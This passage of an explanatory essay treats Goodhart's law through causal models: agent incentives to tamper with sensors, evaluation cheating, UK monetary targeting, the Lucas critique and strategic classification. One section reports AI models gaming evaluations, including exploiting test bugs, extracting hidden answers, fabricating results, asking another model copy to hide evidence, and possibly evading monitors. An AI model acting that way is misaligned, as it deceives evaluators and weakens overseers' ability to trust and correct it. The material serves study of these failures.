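| Lens | yes | yes | yes |
| Diamond | no | yes | yes |
| Arrival of a thief | no, as there is no path from the agent | yes | no |
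| Volume of the radio | yes | no | no |

The last test correctly excludes the thief and the radio, but it allows a possible incentive to control the diamond as well as the lens, since the paths through both end in utility. An incentive is "possible" if some choice of mechanisms and probabilities on this graph produces it. For the agent that has time for only one action, we can tell the two apart by applying the definition directly. The agent's best decision is to cover the lens, which earns a reward of 1. Uncovering the lens while the vault is still unguarded would lower the reward to 0.5, so the agent has an incentive to control the lens. Making the diamond safe would leave the reward at 1, so the agent has no incentive to control the diamond.

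An incentive to change a measuring device does not always point to tampering. The 2019 paper separates incentives for direct control from incentives for information. In its fitness tracker example, the incentives on the step count and on the tracker's firmware are incentives for information. An agent that used the camera to decide where to stand guard would similarly have a reason to clean the lens.

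These results require a diagram whose arrows are causal in the full sense. *Agent Incentives* shows that two influence diagrams can represent the same situation yet imply different incentives, and that the diagram satisfying only a weaker notion of causality implies the wrong ones. The criteria also apply only to diagrams with a single decision.

### Taking the camera off the agent's path

The owner might lock the camera in a steel case, which removes the arrow from the agent to the lens. But the agent could still hang the photograph inside the vault, and the owner would have to anticipate every such route. A more general design removes the arrow from the camera's picture to the reward.

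Fronsdal considers approval systems the most promising approach of this type. Each evening the agent proposes a plan, and the owner rewards it at once according to how well she expects the plan to protect the diamond:

```
plan → owner's approval → reward
plan → lens → picture
```

No path now runs from the decision through the lens to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the lens. If the owner judges correctly, she gives a reward of 0.95 for guarding and 0.50 for covering the lens, so the agent guards.

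The agent no longer has an incentive to protect the diamond either. It guards only because she approves of guarding, so her approval has become the proxy. If the agent proposes an elaborate new lock that she expects to work on 97 per cent of nights but that works on only 60 per cent, it will choose the lock, with a regret of 0.35. The path can also return over time if she uses past pictures to learn which plans deserve approval. Covering the lens tonight then raises her approval of the same plan tomorrow, which gives an agent that takes tomorrow's reward into account a reason to cover it. Fronsdal adds that human approval doesn't scale and that adversarial agents could probably exploit it. He suggests weaker, trusted language models as possible monitors.

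Occasional inspections take less work but leave the path in place. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models an agent that claims success whenever nobody verifies the outcome, because it earns a bonus for the claim. In the vault, suppose the owner visits on a fraction q of mornings and bases the agent's reward on what she finds, and on other mornings bases it on the picture. Covering the lens then earns 1 − 0.5q on average and guarding earns 0.95, so guarding is better once she visits on more than one morning in ten. But the agent still has an incentive to control the lens. If she visits one morning in five, an agent that could both guard the diamond and cover the lens would earn 0.99 on average, compared with 0.95 for guarding alone.

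### AI systems that cheat on their evaluations

Evaluations of AI models have the same structure as the vault example. The goal is the ability to do a task, the proxy is the score, and a model with access to a computer may be able to get a high score without doing the task.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, met this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model can complete it half the time. It defines cheating as any attempt to raise the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it handled those attempts.

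| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as successes treats the proxy as the goal. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the model's behaviour determined which tasks remained in the sample. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

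In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Neither exploit changes how the tests score an answer, so both resemble the rocks more than the covered lens. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* places tampering in the narrow sense under "environment-level" exploitation, where a model alters the medium through which people oversee it, for instance by rewriting the tests. METR's definition of cheating covers both kinds of exploit, and the three time horizons do not show how much of each there was.

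OpenAI's own system card supports the general finding. In it, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results," as quoted by Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR states that the review did not change its conclusions, but also that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

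Later measurements suggest that cheating is widespread but varies greatly between models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, has built a benchmark called CheatBench to measure how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports these probabilities of cheating:

| Model | Probability of cheating |
|---|---|
| Grok | 78% |
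| Gemini | 75% |
| DeepSeek | 75% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% |

These figures apply to the benchmark's own tasks and aren't comparable with METR's. They also depend on how the model is prompted. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's developers, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating, and METR believes that prompts and task wording affect the rates it observes.

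METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), relying partly on a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that METR has added much longer tasks to its tests. Longer tasks extend the range that METR can measure, but they don't settle how to score a model that cheats on them. The commentator Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the still newer GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one user's impression, and it describes a model that gets high ratings from its grader without altering it.

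A low rate of detected cheating is itself a proxy, and a model can achieve it either by cheating less or by hiding its cheating better. We can't tell from the 11 per cent rate for Claude Opus 5.5 which of the two occurred. METR's separate evaluation of that model in September doesn't help, because it covered only research capabilities, not alignment (METR, 2026). Mazeika warns that training may inadvertently teach models to evade their monitors, since evasion is often the most efficient way to get a reward.

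METR therefore found Sol's rather open misbehaviour partly reassuring. If OpenAI could detect and report this, it would probably also notice worse tendencies. METR also credits OpenAI with not training the model against its written reasoning, because such training would have given the model a reason to conceal its intentions. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, because the incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. According to METR, evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell an honest model from one that hides its misbehaviour well, and ordinary tests before release do not give them that access.

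## Monetary targets and relations that change with policy

A measure can fail even when nobody tampers with it. In the early 1970s, British companies moved large sums into bank deposits because banks began offering better terms, and the statistical relation between money and incomes broke down. Goodhart had failures of this kind in mind when he stated his law.

Central banks wanted to control inflation (the goal) and were starting to see the money supply (the proxy) as something they could manage to do so. This works only if the amount of money people hold depends in a stable way on real incomes, prices and interest rates. Economists call an equation for this relation a demand-for-money equation. Goodhart and his Bank of England colleague Andrew Crockett had estimated several in *The importance of money* (1970). Two years later another colleague, L. D. D. Price, judged such equations accurate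 enough to guide monetary policy.

### The equation that broke

In 1971 the authorities changed how they regulated banks. They dropped their ceilings on lending, and the clearing banks, which handled most ordinary accounts, gave up their agreement on interest rates. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted 1984), Goodhart calls the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy".

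Hacche (1974), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, fitted the equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. The test was lenient, because each forecast started from the previous quarter's actual money stock. The equation for M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing time deposits, still forecast too little money in nine of the ten quarters. In eight of those quarters the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. The equation for companies' M3 did worst, with an error of over 11 per cent in the third quarter of 1973. The equation for M1, a narrow measure that leaves out time deposits, had only two errors larger than twice the standard error.

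Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20 per cent, M3 by 75 per cent and companies' M3 by 100 per cent. Hacche attributes the difference to the reform, which let the clearing banks compete for large deposits. They began to issue certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money deposited at interest. The value of certificates held outside the banks rose from about £420 million to £1,470 million in little more than a year. At times a company could borrow from its bank and redeposit the money at a profit, which raised M3 without any change in what the company produced or spent.

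Refitting the M3 equation to data up to the end of 1972 did not fix it. The coefficient on the previous quarter's money rose from 0.64 to 1.01, and a value above 1 means money holdings would never settle at a stable level. Adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit lowered the coefficient to 0.82, but the new equation overpredicted money holdings in three of the next five quarters.

Instead of blaming a change in demand, the economists Artis and Lewis argued that the authorities had supplied more money than people wanted to hold. Hacche replied that this would not explain why M1 showed no such excess, or why companies kept borrowing if they already had too much money.

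### What targeting had to do with it

Hacche's figures show a collapse after deregulation, but Britain had no published monetary target in those quarters, and West Germany began publishing one only in late 1974. *Goodhart’s law* makes a stronger claim about several countries, that by 1975 the relations had broken down most severely for the measure of money each central bank had chosen as its target. It also quotes a remark attributed to Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

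Part of this pattern could be the optimizer's curse. Each central bank tended to choose the measure that had been most stably related to incomes, and the best of several past records is usually partly due to luck. This explains why the chosen measure would deteriorate more than the others, but not why it would end up worse than them.

Later evidence gives the stronger claim some support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes Andersen's comparison of developed economies, which found that in each country the targeted measure had a different relation to the economy from the untargeted measures. But the British breakdown spread beyond broad money. *A transactions demand for money*, a 1978 Bank of England article, describes a general view that the equations had failed since about 1972 whichever definition of money was used, and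 sets out to test it.

In a version of the law that Takeda and Ueda attribute to Goodhart, the velocity of money (income divided by the money stock) becomes less stable as a central bank gets better at controlling some measure of money. This can happen without any change in behaviour. In a demand-for-money equation, money is an effect of income. A central bank that holds the money stock fixed stops it from responding to income, just as holding a barometer's needle stops it from responding to pressure. Velocity then varies in proportion to income.

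### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas gave a more general reason for such failures in 1976. People look ahead when they decide what to charge or how much money to hold, and their expectations depend on how the authorities behave. The coefficients of an equation fitted to their past decisions therefore depend partly on the old policy, and they change when the policy changes.

Suppose that firms set their price rises p before they know the year's money growth m, and try to match it. Extra output y is the amount by which money growth exceeds price rises, with everything in per cent. For years, money growth has been 2 plus half of the previous year's rate, plus a random part that averages 0. Firms have learned this, so

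p := 2 + 0.5 × last year's m

y := m − p

Money growth and price rises both average 4 per cent, and output averages its normal level. Output rises when money growth is higher than firms expected, so money growth and output have a correlation of 0.87. The central bank calculates from the two equations that money growth of 10 per cent every year would keep output 3 per cent above normal. It announces a target of 10 per cent and meets it exactly. Firms believe the announcement and raise prices by 10 per cent, so the coefficient on last year's money growth falls from 0.5 to 0.

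| | Old policy, average | Target of 10%, as predicted | Target of 10%, result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money growth | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Price rises | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Extra output | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The overestimate is 3 points. There is no harm if the bank cares only about output, but there is if it also cares about inflation. The bank would not have detected the problem from the correlation between money growth and output. If the bank misses its target by small random amounts, extra output equals the miss, and the correlation rises to 1.

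A changed coefficient need not cause any loss, either. A believable target of 4 per cent would also reduce the coefficient to 0, but the old equations would still correctly predict price rises of 4 per cent and no extra output.

In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart says his law contains the core of Lucas's critique but is rather more general. Authorities that have set a target want to be seen to meet it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

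### Policy as a variable in the model

In a causal model, an intervention replaces the equation for one variable and leaves the others unchanged, so do(m = 10) cannot change how firms set prices. The pricing equation in the example did change, which seems to break this rule. Mateusz, presenting Justin Shovelain's ideas, points out that an intervention on a variable in a causal diagram can never, strictly speaking, change the diagram. It can appear to do so only if some relation in the diagram depends on a variable that the modeller has left out.

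Here the missing variable is the policy, R, which is 0 under the old policy and 1 under the announced target. The firms' pricing rule becomes a variable too, made up of a constant a and a weight b:

R := 0

(a, b) := (2, 0.5) if R = 0, and (10, 0) if R = 1

m := 2 + 0.5 × last year's m + N if R = 0, and 10 if R = 1

p := a + b × last year's m

y := m − p

The pair (a, b) is a mechanism variable because its value determines how another variable responds to its causes. Announcing the target is now an ordinary intervention, do(R = 1), which replaces the first line and leaves the other four unchanged. Policy affects output through both money growth and the pricing rule. Higher money growth would have added 3 points to output under the old rule, but the new rule cancels that gain.

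The larger model also distinguishes a secret change in money growth from a policy change that firms know about, which the smaller model cannot do. If the bank secretly raised money growth to 10 per cent for one year, it would be intervening on m alone. Starting from an average year, firms would still raise prices by 4 per cent, and the old equations would correctly predict 6 per cent of extra output. The prediction fails when firms learn that the policy has changed.

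Adding a variable solves the formal puzzle, but the bank still cannot learn from the old data what the pricing rule becomes when R is 1, because R was 0 throughout. It needs a theory of how firms form expectations, or evidence from somewhere with a different policy. This resembles an extremal failure because a variable has moved to a value that nobody has observed. However, that variable is the policy, and the proxy may stay in its ordinary range, as it does under the 4 per cent target.

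### Windmills that slow the wind

The relation can also change without anybody forming expectations. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses a model of wind speed to decide where to put windmills, and the windmills then make the model invalid.

Suppose that the wind in a valley blows at 10 metres per second, and that each windmill slows it by half a per cent of that speed throughout the valley. A windmill's power rises with the cube of the wind speed and is 1 megawatt at 10 metres per second. With K windmills,

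wind := 10 × (1 − 0.005K)

power := K × (wind / 10)³

The planner's records come from years without windmills, so they show only the 10.

| Windmills | Wind, metres per second | Predicted power, megawatts | Actual power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 20 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 50 | 21.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 12.5 |

The number of windmills plays the same role here as R in the money example. Once the model includes it, neither line changes, and a planner who knows both lines stops at 50. Unlike in the linear barometer model, the extreme intervention achieves less than the moderate one: 100 windmills produce less power than 50 would have, with an overestimate of 87.5 megawatts and a regret of 8.6.

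The old records may still be useful for choosing a site, because the windiest site remains the windiest if the windmills slow the wind by the same proportion everywhere. But the ranking of sites can change if the windmills mainly slow the wind behind them.

### Changes that merely coincide with the policy

Sometimes the relation would have changed whatever the decision-maker did. In *A Model of Goodhart's Law*, Fronsdal calls this "generalization" and separates it from tampering, which the agent causes. In his example, an agent has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is always in the upper right corner during training, but its position is random during testing, regardless of what the agent has learned. If the maze has 100 squares, an agent that has learned to go to that corner succeeds every time in training and, on average, once in 100 attempts in testing.

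Fronsdal's formal condition is the same as the one for tampering, except that the path starts from the random environment variables instead of the agent's parameters. It rules out very little, because it no longer excludes things the agent cannot affect, such as the position of the cheese or the weather outside the laboratory. If a camera lens can be covered by the agent and also blocked by dust, it meets the conditions for both tampering and generalization. The condition identifies variables through which a change might come, but not what caused a past change.

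Settling that requires asking whether the relation would have changed without the policy. In the British case, the obvious other possible causes are the disturbances of 1973 and 1974, which included the oil shock, a property boom and bust, and sharp swings in interest rates. Three kinds of data help separate their effects from those of the reform.

The M3 equation's errors were significant in each of the first six quarters after the reform, from late 1971 to early 1973, so the oil shock of late 1973 cannot have started the breakdown.

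Another check is to compare M1 with M3, since the reform affected them differently. A general disturbance should disrupt the equations for both, whereas competition for time deposits should mainly disrupt the one for M3. The errors up to early 1974 roughly fit the second pattern. However, households' M3 holdings stayed close to the forecasts until early 1973, and by the first quarter of 1974 the error was almost four times the standard error. Hacche finds this delay hard to explain by the reform, though he notes that households tend to adjust slowly.

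The best evidence would come from the same policy introduced at another time or place. Canada ended its own banks' interest-rate agreement in 1967, and Hacche reports that Canadian money measures appear to have behaved over the next two years much as the British ones did after 1971. The oil shock came too late to have affected the Canadian measures in those years.

Together these comparisons are good evidence that the British reform caused most of the initial breakdown in M3. Andersen's comparison of targeted and untargeted measures is weaker evidence about targeting, because central banks did not choose their targets at random. Rising inflation might also have led governments to adopt targets and people to hold their money differently, in which case the two changes would coincide without either causing the other.

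The opposite mistake is to treat a delayed response to policy as an independent change. Goodhart and Lewis, in *Michael John Artis*, recount an early argument by Artis about shifts in the demand for money that followed the growth of lenders other than banks. Artis suggested that tight monetary policy had encouraged these lenders, though their growth might have seemed accidental. If he was right, a model that treats their growth as an outside event omits an arrow from policy to that growth.

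### A correction when the response is known

Almost fifty years after Goodhart stated his law, he and the economist Christopher Hennessy returned to it in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). They study a statistician who fits a prediction formula to past data that nobody has manipulated, then publishes the formula. The people it will apply to can change their recorded data at a cost, and each of them maximises the predicted outcome minus this cost.

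Take a lender that scores applicants by their savings x, in thousands of pounds:

score = 10 + 2x

Adding an amount a to one's recorded savings costs (c/2)a², measured in points of the score, with c = 4. Each extra unit of recorded savings raises the score by 2, so everyone adds 2/4 = 0.5 units. Every score is then 1 point too high, an error that Hennessy and Goodhart call Goodhart bias. With several items of data, each with a slope βⱼ and a cost cⱼ, the bias is

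β₁²/c₁ + β₂²/c₂ + …

Ridge regression, a standard method that limits the sum of squared slopes to avoid fitting noise, therefore limits this bias too. If the limit is t and every item has the same cost c, the bias is t/c. As the cost function becomes extremely steep (with c = 1), the bias approaches the sum of the slopes' absolute values, which the lasso, another standard method, limits.

The lender can remove the bias completely by lowering the constant from 10 to 9 without changing the slope. Each applicant still adds 0.5 units, at a loss equivalent to 0.5 points, because anyone who refrained would score 1 point lower. Nobody gains from this. A statistician who cares only about accuracy ignores these losses and therefore restricts the slopes less than would be best for society. Averaging two different formulas can reduce the losses. If one formula has slopes of 2 and 0 and the other has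 slopes of 0 and 2, their average has slopes of 1 and 1. The sum of the squared slopes falls from 4 to 2, which halves applicants' losses from manipulation.

The correction is different if the cost depends on the percentage by which people change their data. With the cost (c/2)(a/x)²x and the same c, everyone exaggerates their savings by 50 per cent, so the slope on true savings becomes 3 instead of 2. The lender has to leave the constant alone and lower the published slope to 1.46. Applicants then exaggerate their savings by 37 per cent, which brings the slope on true savings back to 2 (1.46 × 1.37).

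A solution does not always exist. Suppose the item is debt, with a true slope of −2 and the same percentage cost. Applicants understate their debts more as the published penalty grows. The effective penalty peaks at 1 point per unit of true debt, so no published slope can produce the 2 points the lender needs.

Hennessy and Goodhart also propose a general procedure. For each candidate formula, the statistician calculates how people would respond to it and adjusts the old data to reflect that response. The statistician then chooses the formula that predicts best on the adjusted data. In causal terms, the statistician adds an arrow from the published formula to the recorded data. The central bank should likewise have added an arrow from its target to the firms' pricing rule.

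The result depends on strong assumptions: the old data were not manipulated, everyone sees the formula and responds optimally, manipulation does not affect the true outcome, and the statistician knows the costs. The main model also assumes that everyone faces the same cost function. If the cost parameter c is really 2 but the lender believes it is 4, applicants add 1 unit to their savings and raise their scores by 2 points, and the correction removes only 1 of those points. Hennessy and Goodhart note that cross-validation, the usual practice of testing a formula on data held back from fitting, does not detect Goodhart bias. The held-back records also come from the period before manipulation, so they contain no information about c.

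## Applicants who respond to a scoring rule

The lender in Hennessy and Goodhart's model assumes that everyone who raises their recorded savings is faking them. But some applicants may respond to the formula by actually saving more, which could make them more likely to repay. A published rule can therefore change the goal (repayment) as well as the proxy (recorded savings), depending on which responses applicants find worthwhile. In Garrabrant's classification this is the adversarial case, because applicants want a high score and do not share the designer's aims.

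### A jury and a contestant

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe the problem as a game between two players. The Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their recorded features. The Contestant sees the rule and can change those features at a cost known to both players. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so the Contestant does best to change features only when this turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

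One of the paper's examples is the number of books in a child's home, which is strongly correlated with success at school. Suppose a school wants to admit children from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.04. A family will then buy up to 49 books to get a child in. If the school publishes a minimum of 101 books, every family with at least 52 can meet it. If it publishes a minimum of 150, families with 101 or more still get in, while a family with 100 would need 50 more books and won't buy them. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, but families with between 101 and 149 books have to buy books they have no other use for.

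Raising the threshold works because the cost has a simple form. Hardt and colleagues give efficient algorithms for a class of such costs, but prove that for costs in general, even finding a near-optimal rule is NP-hard. This means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

### Gaming and improvement

Buying books in this game never makes a child do better at school. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, drop that assumption. They treat an applicant's response as an intervention on the features in a causal model, which may or may not affect the goal. The improvement that a rule f produces is

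I(f) = E[G after people respond to f] − E[G]

The comparison is counterfactual because it concerns the same people, with the same random terms, before and after they change their features. The rule incentivises improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise.

Suppose a college adds up two marks, one for coursework and one for a test. Each unit of study (s) raises the coursework mark by 1 and the goal, an applicant's understanding, by 1. Each unit of cramming (k) raises the test mark by 1 and does nothing for understanding. Every point of the score is worth 1 to the applicant, and an effort of e costs 2e² for study and e²/2 for cramming. The applicant therefore maximises

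s + k − 2s² − k²/2

which gives s = 0.25 and k = 1. The score rises by 1.25 and the goal by 0.25. If the college expected understanding to rise as much as the score, its overestimate is 1.

Whether a rule incentivises improvement under the definition by Miller and colleagues depends only on whether the average goal rises, so this rule qualifies even though four fifths of the rise in the score comes from cramming. The definition also uses "gaming" both for rules that leave the goal unchanged, which cause an overestimate but no harm, and for rules that lower it.

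If the college drops the test and rewards study alone, applicants stop cramming. The score and the goal both rise by 0.25, so the overestimate disappears, and each applicant saves the 0.5 that cramming cost. But understanding does not improve, because the cost of study and the reward for it have not changed. To raise the goal further, the college must pay more for study. If the rewards come out of a scholarship budget, the college could spend the 1.25 per applicant that it used to pay for both marks on 0.56 units of study, at a rate of 2.24 per unit.

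Dropping the test leaves the goal unchanged only because neither activity affects the cost of the other. If study and cramming compete for the same evenings, we can add s × k to the total cost. If they support each other, for instance because past papers show applicants what to study, we subtract s × k. The table shows how much the goal rises in each case.

| | Reward both marks | Reward coursework only | Reward the test only |
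|---|---|---|---|
| Separate costs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Study and cramming compete | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Study and cramming support each other | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the last row, even a test whose score depends only on cramming gets applicants to study. Miller and colleagues give a similar example. Their rule uses only an effect of the goal, but it still raises the goal because people find it easier to change that effect together with a cause of the goal than to change the effect alone. A designer therefore needs to know how hard it is for applicants to make different changes, alone or together, as well as the causal graph.

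### Incentives as causal inference

Miller and colleagues also prove that designing rules that reward improvement is at least as hard as working out the direction of causal arrows. Suppose a designer can always either supply a rule that raises a given goal or correctly report that none exists, whatever the goal, the data and the difficulty of changing each variable. Suppose also that we know A and B are directly linked, but not which causes the other. We ask the designer for a rule that raises B when people can change A without effort and changing anything else is prohibitively hard. The designer can supply one if A causes B, but must report that none exists if B causes A, because changing A would then have no effect on B. Repeating this for each link gives the direction of every arrow in the graph.

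Observational data cannot generally provide those directions, as the example of the two towns with identical kitchen counts shows. A designer who always succeeds must therefore have causal information from an experiment or a theory.

The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. This assumption fails if, for example, changing the cause raises the effect for half the people and lowers it equally for the other half. Miller and colleagues show that the assumption holds for a broad class of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. They say that their theorems are "not hardness results per se", because nothing prevents a designer from doing the causal inference. A designer can also find a good rule by luck, since the theorem applies to procedures that work every time.

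### Campbell's law

The social scientist Donald Campbell observed that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with a model in which a second agent selects cases before the regulator does. The regulator has the goal G_R and the metric M_R, and the agent has the goal G_A and chooses the metric M_A after seeing the regulator's:

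M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

For example, a company might hire by a test and receive its applicants through a recruiter. Let G_R be 1 for an able applicant and −1 for one who isn't, and let X be 1 for an applicant who tests well and −1 for one who tests badly. The recruiter secretly favours a political party, so G_A is 1 for its supporters and −1 for its opponents. All combinations are equally common. The recruiter forwards everyone with M_A = 1, which means supporters who test well and opponents who test badly. Half the people on this list are supporters, so it looks balanced, but the company gets only supporters when it hires those with the top score of 2.

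The agent's selection need not make the metric less useful for the regulator's goal, although Manheim and Garrabrant write that it does. With or without the recruiter, everyone the company hires is able. But the company does lose something if the variables are normally distributed and the recruiter forwards only applicants with a large M_A, because those applicants tend to have extreme values of X in one direction or the other, which makes the test noisier.

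The paper also claims that if X is normally distributed with any mean μ, G_A and M_A are uncorrelated across all cases and become correlated only among those the regulator selects. But if X is independent of G_A, their covariance is

Cov(G_A, M_A) = μ × Var(G_A)

The correlation is zero only if μ is zero. If X has a mean and standard deviation of 1 and G_A is standard normal, the correlation is 0.71 before the regulator selects anybody. Likewise, if three quarters of the recruiter's applicants test well, μ and the correlation are both 0.5, and three quarters of the people on the recruiter's list are supporters. The company might then notice the bias before hiring anyone.

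### Two cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effects" for the failures that result when a regulator rewards agents by its metric, M_R. The agent's new goal is its old goal plus M_R. The recruiter's case is different because the company doesn't pay the recruiter according to test scores.

In a normal cobra effect, the agent changes one of the metric's causes that the regulator ignored, perhaps because it had never varied. Buying books for the attic is an example, and so is cramming if nobody crammed before the test counted. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects which cases are measured. For example, a school paid by its average exam mark could turn away children who test badly. Its average would rise because of its choice of pupils, without any child learning more.

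The term "cobra effect" comes from a story about colonial Delhi. In the story, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, so people began breeding them. When the payments stopped, the breeders released their snakes, leaving more cobras than before. Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, traces the term to a 2001 book by the German economist Horst Siebert and finds little evidence for the story. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) also calls it apocryphal.

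Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* describes a real bounty in the Madras Presidency, which began paying two annas for each venomous snake in 1872. Within a year it had paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. In May 1873 it restricted the reward to cobras and halved it. A newspaper reported an allegation that people were breeding cobras, but added that there seemed to be no limit to the number people could catch.

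In 1877 the government of Bombay argued, without citing a case, that higher rewards would "put a premium on breeding" snakes. Ten years later it consulted the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary called breeding for the reward "highly improbable". Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official and a supporter of bounties, wrote in 1891 that breeding would never pay, because venomous snakes take so long to grow.

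Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, but it is a conservation group that wants people to stop using the term, and missing records can't rule out small-scale breeding. Still, Fayrer had good reason to defend the bounties and no obvious reason to protect snakes. The story illustrates a perverse incentive but is not evidence that one occurred.

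The naturalists explained the rumour by saying that people who found snakes' eggs kept them until they hatched, then claimed the reward if the young were venomous. This removes snakes from the wild, so it counts as improvement. The society's secretary thought the government should encourage it.

### How responses change the data

Applicants' responses to a rule also affect how well it predicts. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of change, depending on whether the rule uses causes of the outcome or features merely correlated with it.

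Books in the home are a correlated feature. Suppose that 80 per cent of children from homes with 150 books used to do well at school, compared with 60 per cent of those from homes with 110. If an equal number of families with 110 books now buy 40 more, the success rate among children with 150 books falls to 70 per cent. The purchases change both the distribution of the feature and its relation to the outcome.

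If the feature is a cause, such as hours of study, only the first change occurs. Children who raise their hours from five to ten do as well on average as children who always studied for ten, provided that the original hours of study were independent of the outcome's unobserved causes. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It is easier to handle, but it can still move people into a range where the designer has little data, as in an extremal failure.

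Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested training methods on two real datasets, one about card fraud and one about spam. The datasets do not record what happens when people change their features, so the researchers fitted a model to the original labels, treated it as the truth and simulated the responses. They set the costs of responding so that about half the users would respond at first. The table gives averages over 15 random splits of the data. "Net improvement" is the percentage of users whose true outcome became positive minus the percentage whose outcome became negative, and "welfare" is the average user's benefit minus the cost of responding.

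| Training method | Fraud: accuracy | Fraud: net improvement | Fraud: welfare | Spam: accuracy | Spam: net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 66.7% | 0.3% | 0.25 | 75.4% | 0.4% |
| Expects features to change, but not outcomes | 78.4% | 0.8% | −0.16 | 84.0% | −7.2% |
| Expects both to change | 87.8% | 12.2% | −0.65 | 92.7% | 3.1% |

In the spam data, the researchers altered one feature so that it helped within its normal range and did damage beyond it. The second method pushed users past that range and changed the outcomes of 7.2 per cent of them from positive to negative. It also overestimated its accuracy by about 7 points because it assumed outcomes stay fixed.

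In the fraud experiment, the third method was the most accurate and produced the most improvement, but it left users worst off because responding took so much effort. It had an advantage over the other two methods because it retrained over ten rounds on data from users who had already responded. The outcomes came from a fitted model, so the experiment shows how well the methods handle known causal effects, not how real applicants behave.

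### Learning from the responses

Retraining can also reveal which features matter. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) studies a university that publishes a linear formula for predicting success, observes applicants' responses and outcomes, and periodically refits the formula to all its data. Each applicant has a limited budget and spends all of it on the feature that raises the prediction most per unit spent.

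Suppose a university predicts applicants' success from their school grades and the car in which their parents drive them to the open day. The two have always had identical values in the records, but only grades affect success. A formula with a weight of 0.5 on each predicts as well as one that uses grades alone. Once the university publishes the formula, applicants rent better cars. Raising the car's value by 1 raises predicted success by 0.5 but doesn't change actual success. Only a weight of 1 on grades and 0 on cars fits both the old and the new data, so the university stops rewarding cars.

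This is consistent with the theorem about causal arrows, because each published formula acts as an experiment. It leads applicants to change a feature, and the university can then observe the effect. Bechavod and colleagues prove that the estimated weights approach the true weights for every feature that enough applicants have changed. If the university retrains about as many times as there are features, the error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of applicants, so halving the bound takes four times as many applicants.

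The university still cannot learn the weight of a feature that nobody changes. In one example, two features have true weights of 1 and 2, all applicants start with a value of 0 for both, and the university's initial formula favours the first feature. Everyone invests in that feature, and the university learns its weight correctly. But if the university picks the smallest weights that fit the data, it gives the second feature a weight of 0, so nobody ever invests in it and the university never learns that it matters more. The paper's solution is to give untested features a large weight until applicants have invested in them.

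Bechavod and colleagues prove their results but run no experiments, and they make strong assumptions. They assume that the university observes the later success of every applicant, whereas a real university observes only the applicants it admits. They also assume that changing one feature does not affect another, and that the changes are genuine. Cheating in an exam would not improve anyone's later success, so it could not show whether learning improves it.

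### A result from 2026

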